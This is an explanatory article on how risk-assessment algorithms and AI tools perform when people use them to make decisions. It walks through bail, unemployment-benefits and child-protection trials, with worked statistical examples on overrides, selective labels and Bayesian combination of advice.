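# Human-in-the-loop failures: why accurate algorithms can have unexpected effects when people use them

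## How an algorithm's score becomes a person's decision

In a human-in-the-loop system, an algorithm advises and a person makes or approves the decision. Judges in many American courts set bail this way, and doctors, child-protection workers and benefits officers get similar advice. The arrangement is meant to make decisions more consistent while letting a person catch the algorithm's mistakes. But an algorithm that predicts well on past records can still fail to improve decisions once people use it.

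An unusually large share of the evidence comes from criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in judging, explain that this is because a missed court date or a new arrest is a fairly clear fact, so researchers can check a prediction against it. They could not check the correctness of a legal opinion in the same way. One of the best-known tools is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the philanthropic funder Arnold Ventures built from roughly 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA is a table of points whose weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, rounded to whole numbers to keep scoring simple.

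### One bail case, step by step

Suppose police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest a 21-year-old man for theft. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date last year. He has no violent offence on his record and has never been sentenced to jail or prison. A judge must choose between a signature bond, which releases him without a deposit, and cash bail, which he must pay before he can leave.

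Court staff first record nine facts about his age, current charge and history with the courts. These facts don't include his race, gender or job, or the reason he missed that court date.

The PSA then converts these facts into risk scores. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a future event is, and the PSA has one for each of three events: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Under the scoring tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the man gets 1 failure-to-appear point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the recent missed date. These 4 points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed date. These 7 points convert to a score of 5.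 He has 2 points on the violence scale, where a warning flag requires 4. If he were 23 and everything else were the same, his new-arrest score would be 4.

The three scores are only predictions, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge them into one. Turning them into a recommendation, meaning an action that the system proposes, requires a policy rule. Local officials write this rule in a document that the same organisation's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix. Dane County's version was a fixed formula. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which reports a randomised trial there, describes the formula as combining the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour.

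Real formulas are more elaborate, but suppose this one calls for cash bail whenever the new-arrest score is 5 or higher. The man's score meets that threshold, so the formula recommends cash bail. A county with a threshold of 6 would recommend a signature bond for him, even though both counties give him the same risk score.

Next the judge decides. Perhaps the defence lawyer explains that the man missed court because he was in hospital. This is private information, a relevant fact that the human has and the algorithm does not. The judge orders a signature bond, which overrides the recommendation. An override is any human decision that departs from what the algorithm recommended. Overrides are common. In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the recommendation in 948 hearings and departed from it in 232, just under a quarter. In 162 of those, the judge was more lenient than the algorithm. When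 the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in 30% of hearings, so showing it increased agreement only a little.

The last step is the outcome, which the judge's decision does not fully settle. Some people pay their cash bail and go home. Others get a signature bond but stay in jail because another authority has asked the jail to hold them. *Triage Score* (2026), a study of a PSA trial in Utah, therefore notes that "release" in the study means only that the judge required no cash. A missed hearing is recorded as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, while a new arrest is recorded whether or not the person committed a crime. If the man had stayed in jail, nobody would have learned how he would have behaved outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for cases decided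 one way.

### Measuring a prediction on past cases

Before and after a court adopts such a tool, analysts usually test it by retrospective evaluation. They compute scores for past cases and compare them with what happened. No one uses the scores to make decisions during the test. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools, according to Sonoma County's (2023) validation report. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* reports that the PSA has been tested on more than half a million cases nationally.

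An invented example shows what the usual measures capture. Suppose judges released 100 people and 30 of them had a new arrest before trial, which is close to the 29.3% that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research report for Pierce County, Washington. Twenty-five of the 100 had new-arrest scores of 5 or 6, and 12 of these had a new arrest. Another 20 scored 4, and 7 of them had a new arrest. The remaining 55 scored 3 or less, and 11 of them had a new arrest.

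A false positive is a prediction of an event that does not happen, here a recommendation of cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again. A false negative is the opposite mistake, a recommendation of release for someone who is then arrested again. The number of each depends on the threshold.

| Rule: recommend cash bail for | False positives | False negatives | Correct, out of 100 |
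|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Scores 5 and 6 | 13 | 18 | 69 |
| Scores 4, 5 and 6 | 26 | 11 | 63 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 avoids 7 false negatives and adds 13 false positives. The policy in the table with the highest accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is to ignore the scores. This is a known weakness of accuracy when the event is uncommon. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Accuracy also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which few judges would accept. Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

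Validation studies therefore tend to report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a person with a new arrest) has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the invented example, the AUC is about 0.65 with ties counted as half, which is typical. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Severson and Ferguson found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 for the PSA alone, using 22,387 felony cases in Bernalillo County, New Mexico.

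Whether such numbers count as good depends partly on convention. The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* labels anything from 0.64 to 0.70 "good" and anything higher "excellent". The second label seems generous, because a tool at 0.71 still puts about 29 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which a judge needs. If a tool is calibrated, about 20 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% should go on to have a new arrest. Halving all of that tool's predicted probabilities would make them wrong, but the AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change. Conversely, a tool that gave all 100 people in the example a risk of 30% would be calibrated but could not tell any two of them apart. An explanatory leaflet from Advancing Pretrial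 Policy & Research pairs a failure-to-appear score of 1 with a success rate of 89%, and a judge who takes that figure at face value is relying on calibration. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration.

### Three questions

All these measures describe the tool by itself. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often treat as one: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than unaided people do, and whether people decide better when they have it.

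Their notation helps show why the answers can differ. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts missing from the records, such as the hospital stay, and ε stands for noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. The judge then makes a decision, which may also reflect aims other than prediction.

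An AUC of 0.70 is an answer to the first question because it compares f(X) with a coin toss, without using any judge's decisions. f(X) beats g(X, U, ε) if the judge loses more to ε and to inconsistent use of X than they gain from U. The tool's validation data contain no information about this.

Even if the tool is more accurate than the judge, decisions may stay the same, because the judge can disregard good advice. They can also change in the wrong cases, if the judge overrides the tool when it is right and defers to it when it is wrong. Following wrong automated advice is one form of automation bias. A tool that is less accurate than the judge overall could still help if its errors fell on different cases and the judge could tell when to rely on it.

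The PSA has predictive power in most places where analysts have tested it. Yet in Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues, using interim data on 1,891 cases, found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions when the recommendation was available. They also estimated that always following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. That estimate concerns the recommendation, which depends on a policy formula as well as the scores, and a strict formula can produce many false positives even from reasonably accurate scores. The evidence that the PSA predicts outcomes also covers more than half a million cases, while this trial's evidence on whether it improves decisions comes from fewer than two thousand cases in one county.

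### What overrides do to accuracy

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) considers yes-or-no decisions in which a person can follow or override an algorithm's recommendation, which may be correct or wrong. The algorithm's accuracy is the share of cases where its recommendation is correct, whether or not the person follows it. Final accuracy is the share of cases where the person either follows a correct recommendation or overrides a wrong one. Final accuracy therefore equals the algorithm's accuracy plus the share of cases where an override fixes an error, minus the share where an override creates one.

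Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, o the share of all cases that the person overrides, and q the share of those overrides made where the algorithm was wrong. The overrides that fix an error are then oq of all cases, and those that create one are o(1 − q). So

final accuracy = a + oq − o(1 − q) = a + o(2q − 1).

In 100 cases with a = 0.80 and o = 0.20, the algorithm gets 80 right and the person overrides 20. If the person picks those 20 at random, the algorithm will have been wrong in about a fifth of them, matching its overall error rate, so q = 0.20. Four overrides fix errors and sixteen create them, so final accuracy falls to 68%. If the person has some idea where the algorithm fails and q = 0.60, twelve overrides fix errors and eight create them, and final accuracy rises to 84%. If the person overrode only the algorithm's 20 errors, every decision would be right. That would be fully appropriate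 reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

The override rate is 20% in all three versions, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the person is helping. The person improves accuracy only if q is above one half, which gets harder as algorithms improve because there are fewer errors to find. An algorithm with 95% accuracy makes 5 errors in 100 cases. Someone who overrides 20 of its recommendations must reverse at least 15 correct ones, so final accuracy cannot exceed 85%, even if that person catches all 5 errors.

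The formula assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If jailing someone needlessly is twice as bad as releasing someone who then has a new arrest, ten good overrides and ten bad ones may no longer cancel out. Applying the formula to real cases also requires knowing when the recommendation was wrong. In 70 of the Dane County hearings, the judge required cash against the recommendation, so nobody observed what those defendants would have done on a signature bond.

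The formula compares the final decisions with those of the algorithm alone, whereas the third question compares them with those of the person alone. If a judge would get 60 cases in 100 right without the algorithm, then 68 correct final decisions are an improvement, even though following every recommendation would have given 80. If the judge would get 75 right without it, 68 is worse than what either would achieve alone. Complementarity means that human and algorithm together outperform either alone, which in both cases would require more than 80 correct decisions.

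*Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) describes online experiments in which paid participants predicted how defendants and loan applicants would behave. Seeing a risk assessment made participants more accurate in almost every condition. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in the bail experiment still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Participants could not consistently judge how good their own predictions or the algorithm's were, so there is little reason to expect q to rise above one half.

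## What past data can and cannot show, and what trials have found

Researchers who run an online experiment can pick past cases with known outcomes and mark every prediction right or wrong. A court's decisions are harder to mark because each one affects which outcomes can be observed. Retrospective evaluation has to rely on the records those decisions produced, which lack some outcomes, most of the judges' reasons, and any information about how people would respond to a tool they had not yet used.

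### Gaps in the records

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its example and points out that released defendants are not a random sample of everyone arrested.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, so a tool gives them all the same score. Judges release 60 of them, and 12 of these are arrested again, a rate of 20%. If judges chose whom to release more or less at random, it is reasonable to apply the same rate to the other 40 and expect 8 more arrests if they were released too. But judges might have jailed those 40 because of information that wasn't in the records, such as threats that some of them had made to witnesses. If 20 of the 40 would have been arrested again, the true rate for the whole group would be 32%. A tool that predicted 20% would look calibrated on the released defendants but understate the risk of releasing everyone.

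The records look the same in both situations, and collecting more of them doesn't help because they would have the same gap. Some researchers fill the gap with the released defendants' rate and acknowledge the limitation. Stevenson and Doleac did this when they simulated a sentencing tool in Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

The judges' missing reasons create what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. Comparisons of judges with algorithms usually treat each decision as a prediction. A judge who jails someone with a 15% risk of a new arrest and releases someone with a 30% risk then appears to have made a mistake, even if the first defendant is charged with assaulting a partner and the second with shoplifting. The judge may care far more about preventing another assault. In sentencing, judges also consider punishment and deterrence, which a prediction of rearrest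 doesn't measure.

A simulation also needs an assumption about what people will do with the algorithm's output. Analysts usually assume full compliance, so they replace every past decision with the algorithm's recommendation and count the results. This estimates what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, but it leaves out the effect of a judge choosing which recommendations to accept.

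### What a bail simulation found

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is one of the best-known attempts to work around the missing outcomes and reasons. The researchers trained a model on bail records and simulated what would happen if its predictions determined who went to jail. The model used gradient boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

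In one simulation, using the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A court could not have both reductions in full. For example, if judges jailed 300 of 1,000 defendants and the released defendants committed 200 offences, using the model could at best reduce the offences to about 151 with 300 people still jailed, or reduce the number jailed to about 174 with offences still at 200. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that "crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure should not be read as a predicted fall in crimes such as robbery.

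The gains come from how judges chose whom to jail. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient ones, but the additional people came from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than mainly from the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as high-risk when the charge was serious.

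Differences between judges also helped with selective labels. The court assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 27 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 22 miss court. By jailing 10 more people, the strict judge has prevented about 5 missed hearings.

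The algorithm can now choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail. If 8 of those ten missed court, the algorithm's choices would have left 19 missed hearings among the 80 still released, compared with the strict judge's 22. This comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved, because the outcomes of all 90 defendants are known.

This only works for jailing additional people. To lower the jailing rate, or to change who is jailed while keeping the rate the same, the algorithm must release people whom judges jailed. A more lenient judge may have released similar defendants, whose outcomes give some evidence about what these people would have done. But even the most lenient judges jailed some people, and for them there are no outcomes from similar released defendants to use. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore ran the simulation under different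 assumptions about how much private information had influenced those decisions. This shows how sensitive the results are to the assumptions, though it can't show which assumption is right.

Studying bail reduced the omitted payoff problem, because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The researchers also checked other things judges might care about. In the simulations, violent crime fell along with other crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. So it's hard to argue that the judges were simply giving up some accuracy to prevent violence or to treat racial groups more equally.

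Rambachan (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where judges make those mistakes improved on the judges' decisions. Whether it was better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on how one valued the different outcomes. This supports the finding that judges make avoidable errors, but gives less support to letting an algorithm decide every case.

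None of this work tested compliance. A judge who followed the algorithm 90% of the time might get none of the simulated gain. Suppose the algorithm disagrees with the judge's initial view in 100 cases out of 1,000. If the judge overrides it in all 100, they agree with it 90% of the time but make the same decisions they would have made without it. This could plausibly happen in bail hearings. Many of the algorithm's gains come from high-risk defendants with minor charges, and a judge who thinks a minor charge is a good reason for release will tend to override the algorithm in those cases.

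### Randomising what the judge sees

In a trial, researchers can observe compliance instead of making an assumption about it. In Dane County, researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge would receive the PSA's scores and recommendation. The same judge decided 948 hearings with them and 943 without. The judge could ignore the recommendation, so the comparison reflects how the judge actually responded to it. The judge's other aims were presumably the same in both groups.

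Selective labels remain a problem, because the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of hearings in each group, and nobody knows how many of those defendants would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial can still measure the change in the judge's error rate, because this unknown number cancels out.

Here the outcome is a new arrest, and a safe defendant is one who would not be arrested again if given a signature bond. Among all hearings, FN (false negatives) is the share in which the defendant gets a signature bond and is then arrested again, FP (false positives) is the share in which a safe defendant gets cash bail, and TN (true negatives) is the share in which a safe defendant gets a signature bond. The share of all defendants who are safe is s.

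The records show FN and TN, because both concern people who got a signature bond. They don't show FP or s. But every safe defendant gets either a signature bond or cash bail, so

s = TN + FP, and therefore FP = s − TN.

The misclassification rate, meaning the share of decisions that are wrong, is then

FN + FP = FN + s − TN.

Write 1 for hearings with the recommendation and 0 for hearings without it. Because researchers assigned hearings at random, s is the same in both groups apart from chance differences. Subtracting one error rate from the other gives

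(FN₁ + s − TN₁) − (FN₀ + s − TN₀) = (FN₁ − FN₀) − (TN₁ − TN₀).

The unknown s drops out, and the records contain all the remaining quantities. The invented figures below show this for 1,000 hearings in each group.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 180 | 175 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 570 | 585 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |
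| Total errors if 650 defendants are safe | 260 | 240 |
| Total errors if 750 defendants are safe | 360 | 340 |

If 650 defendants are safe, the judge without the recommendation required cash from 650 − 570 = 80 of them. Adding the 180 false negatives gives 260 errors. If 750 are safe, there are 360 errors. The judge is much less accurate in the second case, and the trial data can't show which case is true. But the recommendation removes 20 errors in either case.

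The method also works if one kind of error is worse than the other. If an unnecessary cash bail counts w times as much as a false negative, the change in total harm is (FN₁ − FN₀) − w(TN₁ − TN₀). With w = 2, the recommendation in the table would reduce total harm by the equivalent of 35 false negatives.

The argument needs two assumptions besides random assignment. First, the recommendation must affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would fail if, for instance, a judge told a defendant about a bad score and the warning changed the defendant's behaviour. Second, hearings must not influence one another. A judge who learned from the PSA which facts to look for might also look for them in hearings without the PSA, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to first arrests to make the second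 assumption more credible, but the same judge still decided cases with and without the PSA.

The method's definition of an error is also limited. If someone would be arrested again after release on a signature bond, the method counts cash bail as the correct decision, even if that person would also be arrested again after paying the bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that considering the outcomes under both decisions would generally require stronger assumptions.

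### The Dane County results

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, according to counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The first figure comes from hearings in which the judge had not seen the recommendation, so agreement doesn't imply influence. The increase of 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, is a better measure of the tool's effect on decisions.

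When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge required cash in 43% of hearings without the tool and 52% with it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash in 15% of hearings without the tool and 11% with it. These opposite changes nearly canceled out, so the overall share of hearings that ended in cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%.

There was also no detectable gain in accuracy for men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants when each group was considered separately, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false negatives or false positives. A large effect would have been surprising. If seeing the recommendation only ever moved the judge towards it, it changed about one decision in eighteen. Even if every changed decision had gone from wrong to right, accuracy would have risen by only 5.6 percentage points.

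Comparing the judge with the formula alone is harder, because the formula never decided hearings on its own. In 195 of the 943 hearings without the tool, the formula recommended cash and the judge gave a signature bond, so the records show whether the defendant had a new arrest. In another 89, the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash, so the records don't show whether the defendant would have had a new arrest with one. The formula could have been right, and the judge wrong, in anywhere from none to all of those 89 hearings, depending on how many of the defendants were safe. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore report a range of possible differences, which they narrow by combining information from the hearings with and without the tool.

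Even so, the range for false positives clearly showed that the judge made fewer of them than the formula. The formula recommended cash in 36% of all hearings, and the judge required it in 25%. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant. The researchers also gave the same facts the PSA used to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions too.

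Whether the formula was worse overall depends on how one weighs the errors. For new arrests, the data clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and it did not clearly favour the formula at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The paper's abstract says, without this qualification, that replacing the judge with the risk score would give worse classification. For failure to appear and violent arrests, however, the 2024 preprint reports significantly more errors from the formula even with equal weights.

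The researchers also looked for types of cases where judges should see the recommendation. Their best rule was to show it only when the failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. This reduced the misclassification rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

All of these results are interim. The version published in September 2025 still covers only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final analysis. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) still cite these interim analyses as the trial's results and conclude from the lack of an effect that the technology is "far from having a transformative impact on criminal justice". That conclusion seems too strong for a trial with one judge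 and one county's formula. A less accurate judge would have had more to gain, and so might a judge who received less harsh recommendations.

### Two baselines in a benefits trial

A trial of a language model tool for unemployment benefits shows that past decisions can also be a misleading baseline. When a worker applies for benefits after leaving a job, an official called an adjudicator decides whether they qualify. If the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator has to send them follow-up questions, which can add weeks to a claim.

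For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool for this step with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. One model suggests topics to ask about. The adjudicator selects some or writes other instructions, and a second model drafts the questions. The adjudicator can then edit, delete or add questions. Claims data had to stay on the agency's own secure system, so the researchers used small open models that could run there. The results may not carry over to stronger commercial models.

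Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator worked on ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, with the starting condition chosen at random. Each claim went to two adjudicators with the tool and two without. Because adjudicators differ a great deal, the design compared each person's work with the tool to their own work without it. However, anything they learned from the tool in one week could improve their unaided work in the next, which would hide some of the tool's benefit.

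The trial produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing where each came from. Some pairs included a draft the model had written alone or the questionnaire the agency had originally sent.

The tool did well when judged by user opinion and past practice. All eight adjudicators called it very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited draft to the original questionnaire in 54% of comparisons and preferred the original in 31%. But there were only 90 comparisons, and the p-value was 0.1, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if there were no real difference. The researchers called the result a significant improvement, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

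Across 750 comparisons, reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts that adjudicators wrote with the tool and those they wrote without it (p = 0.37). The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. Questionnaires written with the tool had 4.3 questions on average, compared with 3.8 without it. Adjudicators said the tool helped them quickly confirm that simple claims needed little work, but on complex claims they spent the time it saved on editing its drafts.

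Both results can be true because the unaided adjudicators in the trial also did better than past practice. Reviewers preferred their drafts to the original questionnaires in 56% of 105 comparisons and the originals in 26% (p = 0.001). The model's advantage over the past therefore has two parts:

model − past = (model − unaided adjudicators in the trial) + (unaided adjudicators in the trial − past).

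The second part was large, but the first was, if anything, negative, because reviewers tended to prefer the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's. An agency that looked only at the total would have credited the tool with an improvement people made without it.

Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons for that improvement. The agency selected the participants, who may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator. They worked without a backlog of claims and with all the relevant information on one screen. They also knew they were in a trial, which may have made them more careful (the Hawthorne effect). The trial can't separate these explanations, but a control group working under the same conditions keeps them from being mistaken for an effect of the tool.

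The researchers still think the tool would probably help in ordinary work, especially when an agency hires many inexperienced people during a surge in claims. Their best evidence comes from two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool (p < 0.001), and a previous gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it depends on two people whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers. Testing it would require new staff and a real backlog, which this trial lacked.

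It would also require measuring a different outcome. No claimant answered the questions in the trial, so nobody knows whether a better questionnaire would have led to a more accurate decision about benefits.

### A child-protection trial in which outcomes improved

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed children for months after a decision and found more encouraging results. Their trial took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30% of the reports, and many of the families in the other cases never learn that anyone reported them.

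For families in the treatment group, the team could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a probability of 48%. The tool had an AUC of 0.76. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services, which workers could already look up, and didn't use the new allegation.

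The workers therefore had important information in every case that they knew the tool lacked. In one example from their training, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation whatever the score. In another, a child with a long history may have a high score, but workers should not investigate if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect as state law defines it. Unlike the Dane County formula, the tool gave a prediction without recommending an action.

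In Colorado, Grimon and Mills randomised by household, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again, as often happens. A similar trial elsewhere randomised teams day by day, so a family in the control group could have its score shown the next time it was reported, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The Colorado trial covered 4,681 children and ran for 17 months from November 2020. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

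The outcome measure avoids the selective labels problem. The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records, which show injuries whether or not the county investigated. Unlike a judge's bail decision, which can hide the outcome, the county's decision could change the outcome but not hide it. The hospital records were also independent of the child-protection records used for the tool's predictions.

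The main measure was an index of harm that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, such as those for injuries, substance exposure and avoidable emergencies. Children in the treatment group scored 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60% (p = 0.004), although the researchers had not registered that comparison in advance.

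The trial provides moderate evidence that the tool helped. Grimon and Mills chose the six components before the trial, but not the method of combining them. The result held under several other methods, though it weakened to p = 0.10 when they counted separate hospital visits. All six components moved in the right direction, but none was significant at the 5% level on its own. The trial found no significant change in repeat reports or foster care placements, though it was too small to detect even fairly large changes in placements.

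Two checks make it less likely that chance or some other cause explains the fall in harm. For 11% of children in the treatment group, workers tried to see the score but couldn't because of a technical problem. These children's outcomes resembled those of the control group, as one would expect if seeing the score caused the improvement. The tool also had no significant effect on total hospital visits, so harm probably didn't fall just because families had become less willing to seek care.

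The county achieved this with about the same number of investigations. Workers directed more of them to children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer to children in better health. Without the tool, workers were about as likely to investigate high-scoring children as low-scoring ones, and this hardly changed when they had it. An evaluator who measured only agreement between workers' decisions and the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect. In Dane County, by contrast, agreement increased but accuracy did not.

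Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on how the new allegation fitted it. Notes from the team meetings support this. With the tool, teams appear to have paid more attention to matters such as family structure and recent changes in circumstances. The gains were concentrated in complicated reports, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that the tool estimated how much danger a child was in, whereas workers could also consider whether an investigation would make a difference. If caseworkers already visit the family of a child at high risk, another investigation may add little.

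The trial also produced some evidence on race, though from only about 170 Black children. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two groups were investigated at similar rates. Differences in harm between groups also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported that result as highly significant, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

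The researchers conclude that workers with the tool outperformed both workers alone and the algorithm alone, which would be complementarity. The comparison with workers alone comes directly from the randomised groups, but legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the score alone decided whom to investigate. The researchers therefore had to estimate what would have happened to children whom the algorithm would have treated differently, so the comparison with the algorithm depends on assumptions about unseen outcomes, as the bail simulation did.

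## How people combine the algorithm's answer with their own judgement

Each Colorado team had to weigh a score that mostly reflected a family's history against a new allegation that the score left out. Judges with the PSA and doctors with diagnostic software face the same kind of problem. Bayes' rule, the standard method in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the ideal solution. Comparing people's judgements with its answer helps show what they get wrong.

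### What ideal use of advice looks like

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1/9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how often it occurs in people with a disease divided by how often it occurs in people without the disease. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

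Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, which is odds of 1/9. A doctor's reading of one patient's X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 4, and an AI system's answer has a likelihood ratio of 6. The doctor's reading alone raises the odds to 4/9, or a probability of 31%. The AI's answer alone raises them to 6/9, or 40%. If the two are independent, the doctor can multiply the starting odds by both ratios to get 24/9, or 73%.

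Independence here means that among patients with pneumonia, the doctor's reading doesn't help predict the AI's answer, and that the same is true among patients without it. This is unlikely when both come from the same X-ray. At the other extreme, if the AI's answer already contains everything in the doctor's reading, the right probability is 40%, and a doctor who arrives at 73% has counted the same evidence twice.

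The general rule is

new odds = old odds × (ratio for the doctor's reading) × (ratio for the AI's answer, given that reading).

With complete overlap, the last ratio is 1.5, because 4 × 1.5 = 6. The doctor can't work out this ratio from the AI's overall accuracy. They would need to know how the AI's answers differ between sick and healthy patients whose X-rays looked the same to the doctor.

Ignoring overlap can even move a belief in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease, and the AI rates each patient low, medium or high.

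| Patients | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, X-ray looks suspicious to the doctor | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| No disease, X-ray looks suspicious | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| No disease, X-ray looks normal | 770 | 30 | 0 |

A medium answer from the algorithm occurs in 30% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Half of patients with a suspicious X-ray have the disease, so a doctor who sees one should start at 50%. A medium answer should then lower the estimate to 33%, because only 30 of the 90 patients with both a suspicious X-ray and a medium answer have the disease. Multiplying the odds by 3 would wrongly raise the estimate to 75%. The medium answer is reassuring here because a high answer is more common when a suspicious X-ray really does show disease.

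Another mistake is to give the AI too little weight. This is a form of algorithm aversion, which means discounting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In the pneumonia example, a doctor who gives the AI's answer half its proper weight is in effect using the square root of its likelihood ratio, about 2.4 instead of 6, and arrives at 52%. If the evidence is independent, the correct answer is 73%, so 52% is much too low but still better than the 31% the doctor would have reached alone. If the evidence overlaps completely, the correct answer is 40%, so 52% is too high but closer than 73%, because the two mistakes partly cancel out.

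### When advice adds something new

An AI's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to how much it can help a particular person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, which could change how the patient is treated.

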